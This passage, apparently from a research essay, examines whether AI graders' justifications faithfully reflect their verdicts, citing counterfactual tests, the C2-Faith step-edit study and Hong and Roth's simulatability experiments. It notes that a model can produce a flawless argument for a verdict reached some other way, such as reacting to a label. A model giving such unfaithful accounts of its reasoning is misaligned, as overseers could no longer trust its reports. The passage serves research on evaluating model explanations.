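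Many of the high ratings were deserved, since an explanation can be correct and still leave out a second reason. But the graders were no better at distinguishing explanations that named a genuine reason from those that didn't (54% to 56%). They did much better when asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, with GPT-6 Luna scoring 97%, Gemma 92% and Qwen 67% on the same 50-to-100 scale.

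For a contradiction, the equivalent question is "If the author corrected only the quoted passages, would the document be consistent?" A strong second grader might answer this well, and its answers would reveal justifications that miss part of the problem. They wouldn't reveal whether the first grader had reacted to a label, because a grader that did so could still list every contradiction correctly.

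Checking the logic of a justification also doesn't show what the verdict rested on, because a model can write a flawless argument for a verdict it reached in some other way. The check is still useful for finding bad arguments. In *C2-Faith* (2026), a model replaced one step of a correct mathematical solution with a plausible step that didn't follow from the one before, and graders' accuracy was between 81% and 100%, depending on the type of edit.

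Another test is whether a justification helps predict what the model will do next. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict how three small models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without seeing their explanation of the first answer. Explanations written after the answer raised the share of exact predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while reasoning written before the answer raised it by 18 to 24.

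Much of that gain probably comes from information about the passage in the reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so only the remaining 6 points or so might reflect something particular to Llama. In the paper's examples, the reasoning also seems to cover the second question, which would make the answer much easier to predict.
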